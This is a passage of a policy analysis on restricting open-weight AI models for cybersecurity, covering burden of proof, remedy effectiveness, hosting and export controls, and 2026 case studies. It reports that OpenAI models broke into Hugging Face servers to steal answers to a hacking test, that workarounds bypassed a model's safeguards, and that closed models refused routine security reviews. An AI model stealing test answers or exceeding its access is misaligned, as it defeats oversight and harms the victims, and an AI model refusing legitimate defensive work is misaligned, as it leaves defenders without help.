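**Reporting** rules should need little proof, because they place a small burden on developers and produce the evidence that the other steps depend on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, supports reporting rules for leading developers for this reason. A developer that objects to a particular report should have to explain why it is too burdensome.

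A testing requirement also needs little proof of harm to justify it, but it should apply only to models capable enough to be dangerous. Otherwise its cost will fall on small teams whose models endanger nobody. For measures that need no more proof than this, it is fair to expect the developer to explain why one should not apply.

**A delay** is the first measure that stops a release, and the government should bear the burden of proof for it and for every measure after it. The government should announce an end date and the tests it will run, as in the food-safety agreement. If the tests find nothing, the delay should end automatically. The government should need new evidence to extend it.

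**Limits on hosting** would require model hubs and cloud companies to refuse a particular model. People who already have the weights could still use them, so the government needs evidence about how many would-be attackers depend on those services. The limits can be much narrower, and need less proof, when a file has almost no legitimate use. For example, removing a model fine-tuned to produce sexual images of one real woman takes almost nothing useful away from other people.

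**A ban** needs the strongest proof because it is the most burdensome restriction and ends legitimate uses along with harmful ones. The 50% threshold assumes that a ban would prevent a fifth of the harm. It might prevent far less if attackers could get a similar model from a developer in another country. No amount of proof about the danger would justify a ban that prevented less than 10% of the harm.

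## Checking whether a restriction would reduce the harm

After establishing how much harm there is to prevent, a policymaker still has to estimate what share of it a particular rule would prevent. This share is the remedy effectiveness in the threshold formula. For example, fake sexual images are the best-documented harm from open models, but a rule against publishing new image models would prevent few of them because many of the people who make them already have Stable Diffusion on their own computers.

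### Estimating remedy effectiveness

The estimate depends on who would obey the rule, who could switch to something else, how many copies are already out of reach and how long the effect would last. Suppose a government forbids cloud companies to host a new open model with strong hacking skills. With invented figures, the calculation might go like this:

- Attackers who would rent the model from a cloud company account for 60% of the expected harm. The others have their own copies and machines to run them on.
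- The companies that obey the rule serve 70% of those renters.
- Half of the renters who lose access find no adequate substitute.
- The effect lasts for six months of the two years that the estimate covers, until companies abroad offer an equally good model.

Multiplying the four numbers gives about 5%. If the possible harm is $50 billion and the rule costs $1 billion, the government would have to think the harm about 38% likely for the rule to be worth its cost. An official who used only the 60% on the first line would require a probability of only 3%.

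Even 5% may be too high. The gangs that do the most damage are probably the best at finding another host, so stopping half the renters might prevent much less than half the harm renters cause. The rule could also take a useful tool away from defenders, and if that let through more attacks than the rule prevented, its effectiveness would be negative. On the other hand, the calculation ignores anything defenders do with the six months.

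### Where each measure acts

| Measure | Where it acts | Whom it can stop | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer | Nobody, unless someone acts on the result | Developers abroad who decline |
| Delayed release | Developer | Everyone who needs the weights, for a time | An equal model from someone else |
| Export controls | Chips, unpublished weights, foreign customers | Foreigners who buy legally | Smuggling and published copies |
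| Limits on hosting | Cloud companies | Attackers without their own hardware | Hosts abroad |
| Purchasing rules | Government agencies | No attackers | |
| Removal from hubs | Sites such as Hugging Face | Casual users | Saved copies |
| Penalties for misuse | Offenders | People the police can find and reach | Anonymity |

MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues for mandatory safety testing of all models, including Chinese ones. Testing helps a government avoid restricting the wrong model. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 could not execute arbitrary code in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. Banning Kimi K3 to stop attackers from building exploits would have deprived users of a popular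 model while doing little to hinder criminals. The same test a month later would have produced a much more worrying result for GLM-5.3. The US government cannot compel a Chinese company to submit to testing, but it could require that a model be tested before American cloud providers host it.

American officials and lawmakers have also considered harsher hosting rules. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Restricting hosting is promising because the best open models are so large. The weights of GLM-5.2 take up 1.51 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Most criminals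 would therefore have to rent the hardware. However, they can rent general-purpose servers and load the weights themselves, and the cloud company may not know what it is hosting.

A rule against government agencies buying or using a model doesn't stop a ransomware gang from using it. The rule is better suited to another claimed harm, that a foreign government might tamper with models that run commands on important servers. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, considers this a much bigger danger than attackers adopting open models. If he is right, such rules deserve more attention than they get, although they protect only the agencies that follow them.

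Removing files from hubs works best where most users are casual and the file has no good use, as with models fine-tuned to make fake nude images of one particular woman. Penalties for misuse have the advantage of not restricting other users. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds civil liability for companies that deploy modified models, but points out that liability mainly influences businesses. Criminal penalties might deter a student from making fake images of a classmate, but they are unlikely to deter a gang in a country that does not extradite.

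### What export controls can reach after publication

American export law generally exempts anything that is already publicly available, so it does little to restrict published weights. Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints".

Restrictions can most obviously target what an attacker or rival developer needs besides the published file, such as chips and rented computing, or weights that nobody has published yet. Chip controls mainly affect the next model, by making it slower and more expensive to train. Some chips still get through. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and notes that DeepSeek built R1 despite the controls. A criminal who wants to run an existing model can also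 rent a server for a few days without exporting anything.

An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, objects that licensing the weights themselves would require developers to check who their users were, which would end open access. It adds that export controls do little about misuse at home, because domestic users don't need an export licence. A law could instead require anyone publishing weights to get a licence first, but in the United States this might conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises building that protection into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech.

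### June: two models disappear and GLM-5.2 arrives

The June order against Anthropic concerned closed models, but it is the best recent test of whether other models replace a restricted one. The Commerce Department's letter arrived on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Only one company had to obey, so within hours nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June.

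GLM-5.2 would almost certainly have come out around the same time without the restriction, because a model with 753 billion parameters cannot be trained quickly. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, found the Saturday launch unusual and thought Z.ai wanted to take advantage of resentment towards Anthropic, which had also put hidden limits on AI researchers. The order may have changed the launch date by a few days and enlarged the audience. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that the order had created an opportunity for Chinese companies and raised doubts about relying on American AI.

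An opening for a rival product is a cost to American companies, but it does not mean that attackers found a substitute. GLM-5.2 was a poor replacement for anyone who wanted Mythos 5 to build exploits, having scored 24.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% in the figures Z.ai published. Whether the order kept anything from attackers depends on what they could have got out of Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, and the accounts conflict:

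- Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow trick for getting past the safeguards, which turned up a few minor flaws that people already knew about. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. In that case the order prevented almost nothing.
- Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. In that case GPT-5.5 was no equal substitute, and the order may have kept a serious ability from attackers for 19 days.

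Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, so its account needs checking like any other. But the letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders could not check the government's account either.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models remain available. But it also reports that Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards, so the reversal is at least as consistent with the government having got what it wanted. According to DW, the government had meanwhile tried to limit one possible substitute by asking OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

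A restriction also has to withstand legal challenges. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that by the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, potential access to a technology alone does not count as releasing it under the existing rules. If the courts agree, the government will need a new law to repeat what it did in June.

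### August: what two weeks are worth

When Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, subscribers could still use the model from the first day for as little as $18 a month, and other customers could pay for usage through the API. The delay only prevented users from modifying the model and running it privately. An attacker willing to risk Z.ai noticing could have used the hosted model immediately.

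Defenders could start immediately too, and Z.ai gave vetted security partners early access for testing. In two weeks, a software company could use the model to search its own code, fix the worst flaws and send out an update. If the number of computers exposed to a given set of flaws halved every 30 days once defenders started work, 72% of them would still be exposed after 14 days. That 28% reduction is useful for a delay that inconvenienced users very little.

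Anthropic had already given selected defenders a much longer head start when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave them access, 129 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai's delay added 14 days to that. Small firms without access to Mythos Preview gained proportionally more from those two weeks, if they knew about the delay.

Delaying a model's release once can give defenders time to clear a backlog of old flaws, but it doesn't protect against flaws that appear later. When Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox in September and October, the model worked from newly published fixes, and Mozilla will keep publishing fixes. Defenders need faster updates to protect against new flaws, whenever the model is released.

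### October: China's draft controls

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but let foreigners use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

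The exemption, like the American rule of January 2025, reflects the fact that a licence cannot call back a published file. But China's government can stop a Chinese developer before publication, which Washington cannot do. Webster, writing two months before the draft, argued that China's government had the means to do so, legal or otherwise, and must therefore have judged models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an acceptable risk. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change that judgement.

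The gap between Chinese and American open models gives a rough idea of how long a halt to Chinese releases might delay open models. On 3 December, the best American open model was 84 days further behind the closed frontier in general ability than the best Chinese one, so open models would have been about 84 days further behind if only American developers had released them. The gap could be quite different for hacking. American developers might also have released more if they had faced less competition, or less if they had felt no pressure to keep up.

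A draft with such an exemption also gives developers a reason to publish quickly, since anything they release before the final list takes effect should stay exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes an interim requirement to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This may slow developers slightly, but it did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

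The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim of the draft, but it may not be the main one. Leaving hosted access open keeps foreign customers paying Chinese companies and lets those companies see what the customers do, so the rule could serve either commercial interests or misuse prevention.

### What Hugging Face lost and found

Restrictions can deprive defenders of a tool they need urgently, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its servers, stole credentials and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. The company first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

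Because GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own computers, the company did not have to send the stolen passwords in the records to anyone else. Changing a closed model's safeguards would not provide this additional benefit. Even so, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to prepare for emergencies by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

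No restriction on open weights would have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI's own closed models carried it out. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had broken in to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking with their refusals reduced.

The incident is strong evidence that defenders need some capable open model, but weaker evidence that they needed GLM-5.2 in particular. Its weights had been public for about four weeks, so if Z.ai had delayed their release by three months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model. Nobody has reported how well one would have worked.

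OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. If closed developers approved enough defenders before they were attacked, restricting open weights would hinder defenders less. For now, refusals by closed models also affect routine security work. Ng (2026) reports in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that when his team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of its own software, one stopped early and the other proposed handing over to a weaker model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng campaigns for open models and was promoting the software, but anyone with access to the two closed models can try the same request.

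### Who gains more, and where the users go

Attackers may value open models even more than defenders do. Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models, where a company can watch and block them. He notes that they can also make an open model more useful by removing its refusals and training it further for attacks. He still opposes restrictions, arguing that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, and that skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation without AI.

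Part of Saxe's argument supports a delay. If attackers avoid closed models and defenders can use them, holding back open weights for a while should hurt attackers more than defenders, as long as closed models stop refusing defenders' requests. Saxe does want closed developers to make their models' full hacking abilities widely available, with monitoring. He also relies on the observation that "the sky has not fallen". That was fair on 1 July, but it came before GLM-5.3, and a short quiet period is weak evidence in any case.

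Gomes objects that restrictions move use to places nobody supervises. He argues that if people cannot get a model legally and have no monitored alternative, they turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips, and the authorities see less than before. He cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, also worries about countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and in nine of those countries the regions have no AI chips. For the rest of the world, an American restriction could mean renting from a foreign company or going without.

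His evidence shows that ordinary people get round bans, but it is weaker evidence about the people a restriction is meant to stop. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot at work has moved from a supervised tool to an unsupervised one. A criminal running a modified model on a private server was never supervised, so restricting weights cannot make that criminal harder to see. Displacement matters more for a rule on hosting, which could drive criminals from an American cloud company that keeps records to a foreign one that does not. Gomes accepts that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more people under supervision, though not those determined to hide.

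He would prefer to put the controls in hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running. These controls could eventually apply to private copies. But they would not cover the millions of chips already in use, and they would need an international body to run them, so they would not help with a release due next month.

A restriction that everyone eventually gets round can still be worthwhile if defenders use the delay, which is the best reply to Gomes. If exposure halves every 30 days, the 84 days that a halt to Chinese releases might have gained would leave 14% of the vulnerable computers exposed, compared with 72% after Z.ai's two weeks. If defenders do nothing, all of them stay exposed and the delay only postpones the attacks. A government that orders a delay should therefore arrange for defenders to have the model in the meantime, and check how many of them have fixed anything.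 Some of the most useful work needs no new model. Saxe lists the faults that let attackers into most networks, including control panels open to the internet, logins protected only by a password, and software with flaws that have been public for years.
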